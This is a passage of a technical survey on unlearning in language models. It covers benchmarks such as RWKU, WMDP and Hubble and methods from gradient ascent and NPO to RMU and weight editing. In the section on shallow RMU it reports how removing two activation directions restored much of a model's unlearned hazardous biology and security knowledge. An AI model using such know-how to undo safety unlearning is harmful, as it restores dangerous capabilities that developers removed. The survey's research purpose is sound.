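### Two hundred famous people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses targets that a model has already learned well. From a list of famous people, it takes the 200 with the most Wikipedia views, such as Stephen King. TOFU had avoided targets of this kind.

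In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, an unlearning method receives the model and a person's name, but no forget set or retain set. They argue that supplying the sensitive text again could leak it a second time, and that it would be very hard to find every training document from which the model learned about someone like Stephen King. Instead, they have the model write about the person and then apply an ordinary unlearning method to that text.

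With Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, gradient ascent on text the model had generated lowered the score on questions about the target from 47 to 14, while gradient ascent on Wikipedia passages lowered it only to 38. Jin and colleagues suggest that text a model generates is closer to the knowledge stored in it, while the Wikipedia passages contain much that is irrelevant.

The benchmark has 13,131 test items about the 200 people. Some are sentences with a blank to fill in, some are plain questions, and more than half are adversarial prompts, such as questions in another language or instructions to play an expert. Another 11,379 items cover neighbouring knowledge. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

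In the main experiment, the researchers removed one person at a time from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over 100 people. Training the model to answer that it did not know cut the score on plain questions from 76 to 13, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 86 to 73, so most of the knowledge remained. Instructing the model to act as if it had forgotten cut the score on plain questions to 2, but also lowered the score on neighbouring knowledge from 91 to 56. NPO had a more even effect, scoring 21 on plain questions, 33 on blanks and 73 on neighbouring knowledge. Removing many people at once was much harder. Gradient ascent began to severely damage the model at 30 people, and NPO could not remove the targets while preserving other knowledge.

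With no reference model, a lower score always counts as better. This is reasonable for a person whom the model should not discuss at all, but the score cannot reveal over-forgetting. Later users have also relaxed the rule against supplied text. *RepSelect* (2026) removes knowledge of ten people together, using 801 of the benchmark's passages about them as the forget set and 658 passages about the next ten people as retained text. This still tests the removal of real pretraining knowledge, but no longer tests whether a developer can remove it when given only a name.

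WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, also targets what a released model already knows. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) focuses on hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. According to Jin and colleagues, the forget set consists of research papers and software documents, and the retain set consists of general Wikipedia text. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions to test for the hazardous knowledge, and a model should do badly on these while keeping its MMLU score. WMDP has no reference model either. A model trained without those papers might still answer some questions from ordinary textbooks, but that also counts as a failure because the aim is to limit what users can do. Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection, a method that disturbs the model's internal activity on hazardous text and that many later studies use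 as a baseline.

### Is injected knowledge easier to remove?

*PreUnlearn* (2026) calls the approach of TOFU and MUSE "fine-tuning-then-unlearning" and that of RWKU and WMDP "direct unlearning". Fine-tuning-then-unlearning provides a reference model, while direct unlearning tests the kind of knowledge that most removal requests would concern. If both were equally difficult, researchers could develop methods on the first and expect them to work on the second.

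The most direct comparison so far suggests that knowledge from pretraining is harder to remove than knowledge from fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, to test models that take both images and text. The models knew the real ones from pretraining and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning. When the researchers applied NPO with identical settings to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass in both models, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

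They also make a mathematical argument. If the knowledge came from fine-tuning, a developer can return to the earlier weights and lose nothing the model knew at that point. If it came from pretraining, they prove under certain assumptions that lowering the model's score on the target by γ lowers its score on other concepts by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where K, μ and ε₀ are constants. The first term grows with the square of γ, so this minimum cost rises faster and faster as a developer demands more forgetting. The argument about fine-tuning is less useful than it looks, though. Returning to the old weights also erases everything else that the fine-tuning taught, which in TOFU includes at least 180 authors whom the model has to keep.

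Pretrained knowledge may still be removable even if models forget it more slowly. Chew and colleagues show that a method can look useless at one learning rate and outperform another method at a different one. After they tuned each method, one called SCRUB cut Qwen3-VL's accuracy on classification questions with images of real targets from 89% to 3%, while accuracy on concepts the model should keep fell by less than three points. However, the model still answered 41% of text-only questions about the same targets correctly.

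For text-only models, the evidence is less direct. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that one method removes both pretrained knowledge and facts about TOFU's fictional authors added by fine-tuning, in two models with seven and eight billion weights. The two sets of targets were not matched, so the results don't show which kind of knowledge is harder to remove.

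### Inserting facts during pretraining

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided the choice by pretraining their own models, in pairs with one or eight billion weights. In each pair, the standard model was trained on ordinary web text. The other was trained on the same text with added documents, including passages from old books and invented biographies with details such as a birthplace, university and email address. The researchers chose at random how often each document appeared, from never to 256 times, and removed web pages that matched the insertions. The insertions made up 0.016% of the larger training set of 500 billion tokens.

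Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the documents that the larger model had seen 256 times. Half formed the forget set, and the model was supposed to keep the other half. An ideal method would bring the model down to the level of the standard model on the forget set and change nothing else. They tried three methods, including representation misdirection, with many settings for each, and none reached this goal. All of them weakened the model's memory of the forget set but also damaged its memory of the documents to be kept, even though these were about different people or came from different passages. Using the documents to be kept as the retain set, instead of general Wikipedia text, did not change the overall pattern.

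The standard model is not quite the right reference because it was trained on none of the inserted documents. A true reference model would have been trained on the half to be kept, and would have learned the fixed wording that all the invented biographies share. TOFU had the same problem, where a model trained on data about none of the authors did not match the reference model. This affects the exact target, but it does not explain the damage to the other documents.

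A text that appears 256 times word for word is also an extreme case. For biographies that appeared once, membership inference on the same model was barely better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.57. Timing matters too. In a smaller model, documents inserted only during the first quarter of pretraining had left no measurable memory by the end, while those inserted only in the last quarter were easier to extract than documents spread over the whole run. TOFU and MUSE add their facts after pretraining, when no later training can weaken them. A rare fact from early in pretraining may therefore need no unlearning, and the harder cases are likely to be facts that kept appearing in the training data.

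Few groups can repeat such an experiment, because the Hubble project used about 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Even so, its largest training set is only a thirtieth of the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.

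## Methods that train the model away from the forgotten text

Most of the methods that these benchmarks compare give the model a short extra round of training with a different loss. In its general form, this loss is

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The forget term falls as the model gives the forget set less probability. The retain term, usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, rises if the model gets worse at text it should keep, and the number λ sets how much that counts. The methods differ mostly in the forget term.

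### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent uses the simplest forget term, log p(y | x), where y is the forgotten text and x is the question or prompt before it. Lowering this term raises the ordinary loss on y, which should roughly undo the training on the forget set. In practice, gradient ascent tends to ruin the model, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why.

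The ordinary loss has no upper limit. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to it, and a token with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ adds 230, so training can always raise the loss further by making the text less probable.

The steps also grow as forgetting proceeds. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and turns the logits into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the logit of the forgotten token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor rises from 0.01 at p = 0.99 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. In ordinary training, the same factor makes the steps shrink as the model learns a text, but in gradient ascent the steps stay at full size after the model has forgotten it.

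Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result for transformers by Garg and colleagues, who prove that gradient ascent drives values inside the network's feedforward layers towards infinity, and that the weights and gradients grow without bound.

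When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU's 1% split, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell drastically. Stopping at the peak is difficult because they found no pattern in when it occurs, and because measuring forget quality requires a reference model that a developer normally lacks.

Some of the damage comes from treating every token in the forget set as something to forget. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gives the example of a passage in which Harry Potter introduces himself with the words "My name is". Any English reader can fill in the next word without having read the novels, so raising the loss on "Harry" would mostly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is".

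### Gradient difference and the KL penalty

Two early fixes add a retain term but leave the forget term unchanged. One of them, gradient difference, adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues randomly sampled one retained example for each forgotten one, which kept the computation within the benchmark's limit.

The other repair, the KL penalty, compares the model's predictions on retained text with those of the original model, meaning the model before unlearning. At each position it adds

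KL = Σ p_original(v) · log( p_original(v) / p_current(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The penalty is zero if the two sets of predictions agree, and it grows as they move apart. If the original model gave "shop" a probability of 60% and "store" 30%, the penalty holds both near those values. Gradient difference would raise whichever of the two words the retained text happens to contain.

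Neither repair weakens the push away from the forget set or gives it a stopping point. Maini and colleagues think gradient difference probably swung back and forth on TOFU because the balance between the two losses was unstable.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term itself. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. The DPO loss for one pair is

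−(1/β) · log σ(β·r₊ − β·r₋)

where r₊ is the logarithm of the preferred answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and r₋ is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that the developer chooses.

The forget set supplies a rejected answer but no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped r₊ and doubled the constant in front, which gives negative preference optimisation (NPO):

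L_NPO = −(2/β) · log σ(−β·r) = (2/β) · log(1 + e^(βr))

Here r is the log ratio for the forgotten text. Papers on NPO call the original model the "reference model", which can be confusing because TOFU uses that term for a model that was not trained on the forget set.

The NPO loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is

2σ(βr) × the gradient of log p(y | x)

The second part is the gradient used in gradient ascent. The factor in front is 1 at the start, when r = 0, and shrinks as the text becomes less probable. The table gives the factor for β = 0.1 and shows what each value of r means for an answer of 40 tokens.

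| Log ratio r | Factor 2σ(βr) | Average token probability, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −10 | 0.54 | 78% |
| −20 | 0.24 | 61% |
| −50 | 0.013 | 29% |

As β approaches zero, the factor stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. With a larger β, the factor gets very small but never reaches zero, so the model keeps drifting, but more and more slowly. In the same logistic regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

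Of the methods tested on TOFU's 10% split, only NPO with a retain term reached a meaningful forget quality while largely preserving utility. When the weight on the retain term was raised to 12, its forget quality also passed the 0.05 threshold for forgetting 90% of TOFU's fictitious authors, with a utility above 0.55.

The retain term also helped with forgetting. On the 10% split, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility, but raising it further to 5 lowered forget quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retained examples preserve the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. The model then gives a fluent wrong answer, as a model never trained on the author would.

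### SimNPO

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to NPO's comparison with the original model, because the drop in a text's probability is a poor measure of how much of the text the model still remembers. Suppose a model has memorized one of two 40-token answers much better than the other, so that the tokens have an average probability of 0.95 in the first and 0.47 in the second. After the log probability of each answer has dropped by 20, NPO's weighting factor is 0.24 for both. But the tokens of the first answer still average 0.58, which is higher than the second answer's average before unlearning. On strongly memorized examples from TOFU, Fan and colleagues found that NPO's forget quality was close to zero.

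Answer length causes a similar problem. NPO scored 0.81 on the longer half of the answers in the 5% split but only 0.58 on the shorter half. Fan and colleagues suggest that long answers are easier to forget because the original model is worse at them, so further unlearning on them is wasted. The log probability of an answer is also a sum over its tokens, so long answers have a larger effect on the weights.

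Simply deleting the original model from NPO's gradient would leave plain gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead replaced r with the average log probability per token:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) · log p(y | x) )

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. (The full formula has an extra margin, which they normally set to zero.) The gradient is again that of gradient ascent times a factor, but the factor now depends on how probable the average token still is, and includes a division by |y|. With β = 1, the factor before that division is 0.97 when the average token has a probability of 0.95, and 0.18 when it has a probability of 0.1. SimNPO also distinguishes between examples from the first step, whereas NPO starts with a factor of 1 for all of them and so behaves like gradient ascent early on.

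One experiment tested the effect of length alone by training a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences, then making it unlearn some that were 20 steps long and some that were only 5. Making the model forget the short sequences as thoroughly as the reference model hurt performance on the retained sequences more with NPO than with SimNPO.

On TOFU's 5% split, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO, and both had a utility just under 0.6. But ROUGE scores fell sharply on the retained invented authors, who are the most similar to the forgotten ones, from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO.

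### Supplying a different answer

Another approach trains the model on a replacement answer. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues paired each forgotten question with one of 100 ways of saying "I don't know", then applied ordinary training to these pairs and the retain set. This loss does not directly lower the probability of the right answer. In RWKU, similar training left most of the knowledge in place.

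The replacement is also the same for every question, so the model can learn to refuse in general. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way, or with DPO, claimed not to know common-sense things. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) add that a stock refusal is very different from the answer the model would otherwise give. Teaching the refusal therefore requires larger changes to the weights, which can make the model's answers worse.

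Their own method, AltPO, uses plausible wrong answers instead. They prompt the model to rewrite each forgotten answer with different facts. For a question about what happened to the pharmacist's business, the new answer might be that she sold it to a chain. They then apply the DPO loss with the rewritten answer as the preferred one and the true answer as the rejected one. They also train on the retain set with an ordinary loss so that the model keeps that knowledge.

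A model trained on a single false replacement answer would learn to state it with confidence. AltPO therefore generates several for each question, so that the model becomes unsure which is right. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out answers in which the model has little confidence. Developers would still be training a model on falsehoods about a person, which is harder to defend for a real pharmacist than for an invented author.

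GPT-4o mini judged whether responses about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. On the 10% split, the reference model scored 1.0, AltPO 0.86, and "I don't know" training with the DPO loss 0.65. NPO scored only 0.20, although its forget quality of 0.68 was nearly as high as AltPO's 0.74. Some of the faulty answers were nonsense, and others changed the name of the person in the question.

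### Generic labels for Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich had used replacements a year earlier, but chose them token by token. For each position in the Harry Potter novels, they combined two methods to estimate what a model not trained on the books would predict next.

The first starts by training the model further on the novels, which makes it even more inclined to continue any text in their style. Tokens whose logits rise during this training are probably specific to the books. Eldan and Russinovich lower those tokens with the formula

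v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original)

where each v is the list of logits for all possible next tokens, the reinforced model is the one with the extra training, and α is 5. This sometimes fails. If the original model favours "Ron" and the reinforced model favours "Hermione", the logit for "Ron" may not rise, so the formula leaves "Ron" as the prediction.

The second technique replaces the text's distinctive terms with generic ones, such as "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 of these terms and their substitutes. The original model then processes the altered text, and its predictions become the training labels for the unaltered text. After the words "Harry Potter studies", for example, the label might be "art" instead of "magic".

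Training the model to predict a substitute every time a name appears would create contradictions. If a character called Harry said his own name, the label would be the substitute "Jon", and the model would learn to have people introduce themselves under the wrong name. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left each term out of the loss after its first appearance in a block of text.

The final training took about one hour of GPU time, compared with 184,000 hours to pretrain the model, Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 graded the model's completions of 300 prompts for familiarity with the Harry Potter books, and the score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When asked for Harry Potter's two best friends, the trained model named a talking cat and a dragon. Results on general benchmarks fell only slightly, for example from 0.440 to 0.414 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

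Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) reports that the unlearned model's familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's, but that it answered trivia questions about the series roughly as well. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), a model that had apparently unlearned facts about Harry Potter still gave correct ones when asked in Russian who he is.

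These results fit those from MUSE, where most of the facts also remained. The training changes how the model continues passages from the books and from English texts about them, which look quite different from trivia questions or questions in Russian. The method also relies on distinctive names, and Eldan and Russinovich expect it to have more trouble with non-fiction, which has fewer of them.

### Stopping when the forgotten token has rivals

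None of these losses indicates when to stop. Developers usually train for a fixed time, save several versions of the model, and test them afterwards to choose one. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, build the stopping point into the loss. Their method, MASC, gives the model the true beginning of a forgotten text and compares the next token's logit with those of its k likeliest rivals. In its simplest form, the margin at position t is

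mₜ = z(yₜ) − log Σ exp(z(v))

where z is a logit, yₜ is the true next token, and the sum runs over the k rivals v. A margin of zero means that the true token is exactly as probable as the rivals combined. More generally, a developer chooses a limit ρ on the token's share of the probability that it and its rivals have together. The share is at most ρ whenever the margin is at most log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

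The forget term penalises only tokens whose margin is above the limit or within a small safety distance of it. For those tokens, training lowers the true token's logit and raises the logits of competing tokens. A KL penalty helps preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set. Training stops when the average fraction of tokens above the limit, measured over a sample of 8 to 16 forgotten texts, is at most α.

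Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that if at most a fraction α of the tokens in a text of T tokens exceed the limit, then

p(y | x) ≤ ρ^⌈(1−α)T⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A token's probability among all tokens is no greater than its share among itself and a few rivals, so each token within the limit has a probability of at most ρ. The remaining tokens have a probability of at most 1, and multiplying everything together gives the bound. For a passage of 100 tokens with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the model would reproduce the whole passage with a probability of at most 0.5⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷.

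The bound applies only to one exact wording after one prompt, and Di Gennaro and colleagues say that it does not directly control paraphrases. The model could still reveal the pharmacist's bankruptcy in other sentences. The stopping rule also doesn't ensure that the bound holds for every text in the forget set, because it uses an average over a small sample. Depending on how a developer sets ρ and α, even a reference model may fail the condition, because many words in an unseen article are easy to predict.

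On TOFU's 10% split, MASC took 88 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, while six other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, it took 65 seconds and the others took between 290 and 2,648. The comparison favoured the other methods in one respect, because it left out the time their users would spend choosing among saved versions. However, MASC trained only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA adapters, which may account for some of its speed.

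On the novels, the unlearned model also came close to the reference model. It scored 31 on questions about the books and 65 on retained knowledge, compared with 30 and 69 for the reference model. The result was worse on the news articles, where the score for retained knowledge fell from 55 to 23.

### Treating retention as a limit

With a fixed weight λ, a developer has to guess before training how much protection the retain set will need. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) instead sets a limit on the retain loss and adjusts the weight during training to enforce it.

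The forget term in BLADE makes the model uncertain about the next token. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), which is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For each position in the forgotten text, the term is

max(0, τ · log V − H)

where τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches the target, the gradient for that position is exactly zero, whereas under NPO it only becomes small.

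Let v be the amount by which the retain loss exceeds the limit. The full loss is

L = L_forget + λ·v + (c/2) · max(0, v)²

where c is a constant. After each step in which the retain loss is over the limit, λ rises in proportion to v. When the loss is under the limit, λ falls again, but much more slowly, so one violation leaves the retain set with stronger protection for a long time. Before each forgetting step, BLADE also takes a few ordinary training steps on the retain set to repair earlier damage. It changes only LoRA adapters.

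Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in tests on the Harry Potter novels. Without the limit, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.66 to 0.09. Using gradient ascent as the forget term lowered it to 0.06, even with the limit in place, while omitting the repair steps lowered it only to 0.63. On the news articles, BLADE stayed stable through four consecutive removal requests, while PDU, an earlier method that also uses constraints, collapsed after two. BLADE usually took one and a half to two times as long as the other methods but needed much less memory.

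BLADE forgets too much. On TOFU's 10% split, with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, BLADE had a ROUGE score of 0.04 on the forgotten authors, compared with 0.38 for the reference model. The paper's overall score ranks BLADE (0.80) above the reference model (0.68) because less overlap with the forgotten answers raises the score.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to one, so lowering the probability of the forgotten text raises the probability of other text. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO don't specify what should replace the forgotten text. Di Gennaro and colleagues note that such a loss can fall because the model shifts probability to a few other continuations, spreads it across many, or gets worse at predicting text.

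When training lowers the probability of the forgotten text, much of that probability may move to the same fact in other words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked the probability during training and found that both gradient ascent and NPO first shifted it to answers the model was already likely to give, many of them rewordings of the forgotten one. Gradient ascent later weakened this effect because it damaged the whole model, but with NPO the effect persisted. A model that has unlearned the sentence "she went bankrupt" could therefore become more likely to write that she was insolvent.

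MASC moves probability to whichever alternatives the model already produces, and BLADE trains the model toward uncertainty. Only AltPO and "Who's Harry Potter?" try to estimate what a model that never saw the text would write. Both normally base the estimate on the model that has learned the forget set. AltPO prompts that model to invent other facts, while "Who's Harry Potter?" hides the names that would trigger its knowledge of the books.

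## Methods that change activations, edit weights or filter answers

The losses in the previous section mostly specify what the model should write, and training determines which weights change. Other methods intervene at a chosen point. Some scramble the activations, which are the numbers passed between the model's layers. Some overwrite the few weights thought to hold a fact, and some leave the weights unchanged and adjust the answer as the model writes it.

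### Scrambling activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of a few thousand numbers for every token, called an activation, and the next layer works from it. Representation misdirection (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, trains the model to produce useless activations on the forget set. Its loss has two terms:

L = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

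Here h(t) is the activation at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. The vector u is a random direction fixed before training, c scales it, and α sets how much the retention term counts. The first term pulls activations on forgotten text towards c·u, while the second keeps activations on retained text close to their original values. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the gradient runs backwards from the chosen layer, so training changes weights at or before that layer. Later layers are unchanged but receive scrambled input.

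Xu and colleagues report that RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP's biology and security questions while largely preserving its MMLU scores. RMU does less well on TOFU. When *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) tested it on the 10% split with Llama 3.1 8B, utility fell to 0.69 of its original level, compared with 0.82 for NPO. The benchmarks probably differ because of their retain sets. Research papers on pathogens look little like general Wikipedia text, so the model can easily learn when to scramble its activations, whereas TOFU's questions about forgotten and retained authors look almost the same.

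Moving the activations for all forgotten text to one point also removes more than the facts. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that later layers then cannot tell whether a question is about the occupation of an author's father or his mother, so the model must give the same occupation for both or no answer. A model that had never seen the author would guess each one separately.

### Evidence that the change is shallow

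Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. It wrote gibberish when they asked about either subject. From the targeted layer onwards, its activations on these prompts were very different from the original model's and much larger. The model had in effect learned to add a large random vector to its activations whenever a hazardous subject came up.

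They estimated this vector separately for each subject by averaging the difference between the two models' activations. They then removed those two directions from the unlearned model's activations, without further training. The model became coherent and regained well over half of the accuracy it had lost in biology and a little under half in security. Much of the knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights.

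The rest did not come back. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that some neurons that used to help with hazardous text now write the random vector instead, but their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests used to argue that unlearning is shallow add substantial new information to the model. This objection seems weak here, because deleting two directions adds almost no information that could help answer a biology question.

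*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains mathematically why RMU's changes are shallow. The gradient of RMU's forget term is proportional to h(t) − c·u, and activations vary mainly along a few dominant directions. The changes therefore concentrate in those directions, where later training can easily reverse them. The paper's variant changes activations only along the minor directions.

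Other variants change the target. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes one that adjusts c to the size of the activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU as unselective and pushes only the features that matter most to the forget set. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) mentions another variant that replaces the random vector with one that leads to a refusal.

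Even a precise change to activations may affect only what a model writes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many features, which each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Google's Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but not from understanding it. By analogy, a model that no longer says the pharmacist went bankrupt might still use the fact when someone asks whether to lend her money.

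### Locating a fact and overwriting it

Knowledge editing is based on the idea that a model stores a fact in particular weights. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part ends by multiplying a vector k by a weight matrix W, and the result m = Wk becomes part of the activation. Editing methods treat this as a lookup, with k as the key and m as the stored value. For the pharmacist, the key would come from the last token of her name, and the value would encode what the model associates with her.

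Causal tracing is the usual way to find the layer:

1. Run the model on a prompt about the fact, and record its activations and the probability of the right answer.
2. Corrupt the model's representation of the subject's name, so that this probability falls.
3. Keep the name corrupted but restore the recorded output of one layer's feed-forward part, and measure how much of the probability returns.

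Averaged over many prompts, the recovery shows which layers matter most for the answer. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, then rewrites W in one layer so that the key k* leads to a new value v*:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that other text produces. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The output for any other key k changes by the same vector, scaled by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*, which measures how much k overlaps with k*. The pharmacist's edit therefore partly applies to any person whose name produces a similar key.

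MEMIT, a later method by Meng and colleagues, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit projects the change Δ so that ΔK₀ = 0, where the columns of K₀ are keys for knowledge that should stay. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which also uses this kind of projection, reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU.

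These editors replace one fact with another. To delete a fact, a developer replaces it with a value that leads to no answer, such as the end-of-text marker. Xu and colleagues caution that an edit is evidence of removal only to the extent that someone has tested whether the old association still influences the model.

### What deletion by editing costs

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also requires the layer's new output to be orthogonal to its old outputs for the forgotten facts. If those old outputs are the columns of M, the method constructs a projection P with MᵀP = 0 and applies it to everything the layer produces. A formula then gives the new weights in one step. For larger batches, a second version, ZeroUnlearn-GD, finds the weight change by gradient descent and, like AlphaEdit, protects a sample of other keys.

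The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, after an attempt to delete 1,000 facts from each of two datasets, MCF and ZsRE. "Old answer" is the average probability of the forgotten answer, in per cent, and "reworded" is the corresponding score for paraphrased questions. "Neighbours" is accuracy on related facts that the model should keep. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty in predicting ordinary text. A value of 13 is equivalent to a choice among 13 equally likely tokens.

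| Method | MCF: old answer | MCF: reworded | MCF: neighbours | MCF: perplexity | ZsRE: old answer | ZsRE: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | over 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the new answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63.7 | 25.1 | 24.6 |
| ROME | 21.9 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 33.7 | 29.6 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
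| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 27.7 | 28.0 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Gradient ascent removed every answer by destroying the model. The editing methods kept perplexity close to its original level, but on MCF those that removed more of the old answers also damaged more neighbouring knowledge. ZeroUnlearn-GD eliminated the old answers but reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts by two-fifths. AlphaEdit nearly eliminated the old answers to the original questions but left about half of their probability when the questions were reworded. ROME changed almost nothing, which is odd for a method that replaces facts and may reflect how the researchers applied it.

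On ZsRE, none of the editors came close to deletion. ZeroUnlearn-GD left three-quarters of the original probability in place. On the easiest level of RWKU, which covers real famous people, the one-step version lowered the score only from 39.7 to 35.7, with a margin of error of 3.8. Lin and colleagues describe the MCF result as complete removal, but results on the other two datasets do not support such a strong description.

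Mapping the forgotten facts to "Hello." worked about as well as mapping them to the end of the text or to "I don't know.", but the number of facts mattered more. As the one-step version went from forgetting 10 MCF facts to 1,000, accuracy on neighbours fell from 20.6% to 12.2%, while the probability of the old answers rose from 1.0% to 6.7%. This may be partly because P removes up to one direction per forgotten fact from the layer's output for all text. Running time also grew, from a few minutes to more than three hours.

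### Does locating a fact help to remove it?

In both Llama models that Lin and colleagues used, causal tracing for the subject's name pointed to early layers, but editing those layers significantly damaged the models' general abilities. They instead edited middle layers, where restoring activations at the last token of the prompt had the greatest effect.

They also compared NPO restricted to the three layers that ZeroUnlearn edits with NPO applied to all weights. The restricted version forgot less on all four datasets, though most of the differences were within the margin of error, and it did not consistently protect neighbouring facts better. Causal tracing finds where restoring an activation brings an answer back, but changing the weights there may not be the best way to stop the model from giving that answer.

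A key also covers only some of the prompts that ask for a fact. The question "Which local pharmacist went bankrupt in 2009?" doesn't contain the pharmacist's name, so it may not produce the key that the developer edited.

PISCES, a method that Xu and colleagues review, tries to remove a whole concept instead of a single association. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the concept, then edits the matching directions in the feed-forward weights. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it removed only modestly more of the concept than competing methods, but it did less collateral damage and made the concept harder to restore by retraining. This is better evidence for targeted editing, although the method misses any part of the concept that the features don't capture and doesn't edit the attention weights.

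### Subtracting a task vector

Task arithmetic avoids the search for a location. A developer trains a copy of the model further on the forget set and records how much every weight changed. This list of changes is the task vector, τ = θ_copy − θ. The developer then moves the original model the opposite way:

θ_new = θ − s·τ

where s sets the strength. "Who's Harry Potter?" applied a similar idea to logits, lowering the tokens that extra training on the novels had made more likely. Because the extra training is ordinary training, it avoids the runaway loss of gradient ascent, although too large an s can still ruin the model.

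The method assumes that learning the text a second time moves the weights in the same direction as learning it the first time. That is doubtful for a well-memorized text, because the model already predicts its tokens confidently, so the gradients are small and there is little left to learn about the facts. The task vector may then consist largely of style and ordinary vocabulary, which the model should keep. Xu and colleagues describe SSU, a refinement for repeated copyright requests. It identifies the weight changes tied to the protected content before removing them, and adds training on random labels to balance forgetting with general language ability.

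### Prompts as filters

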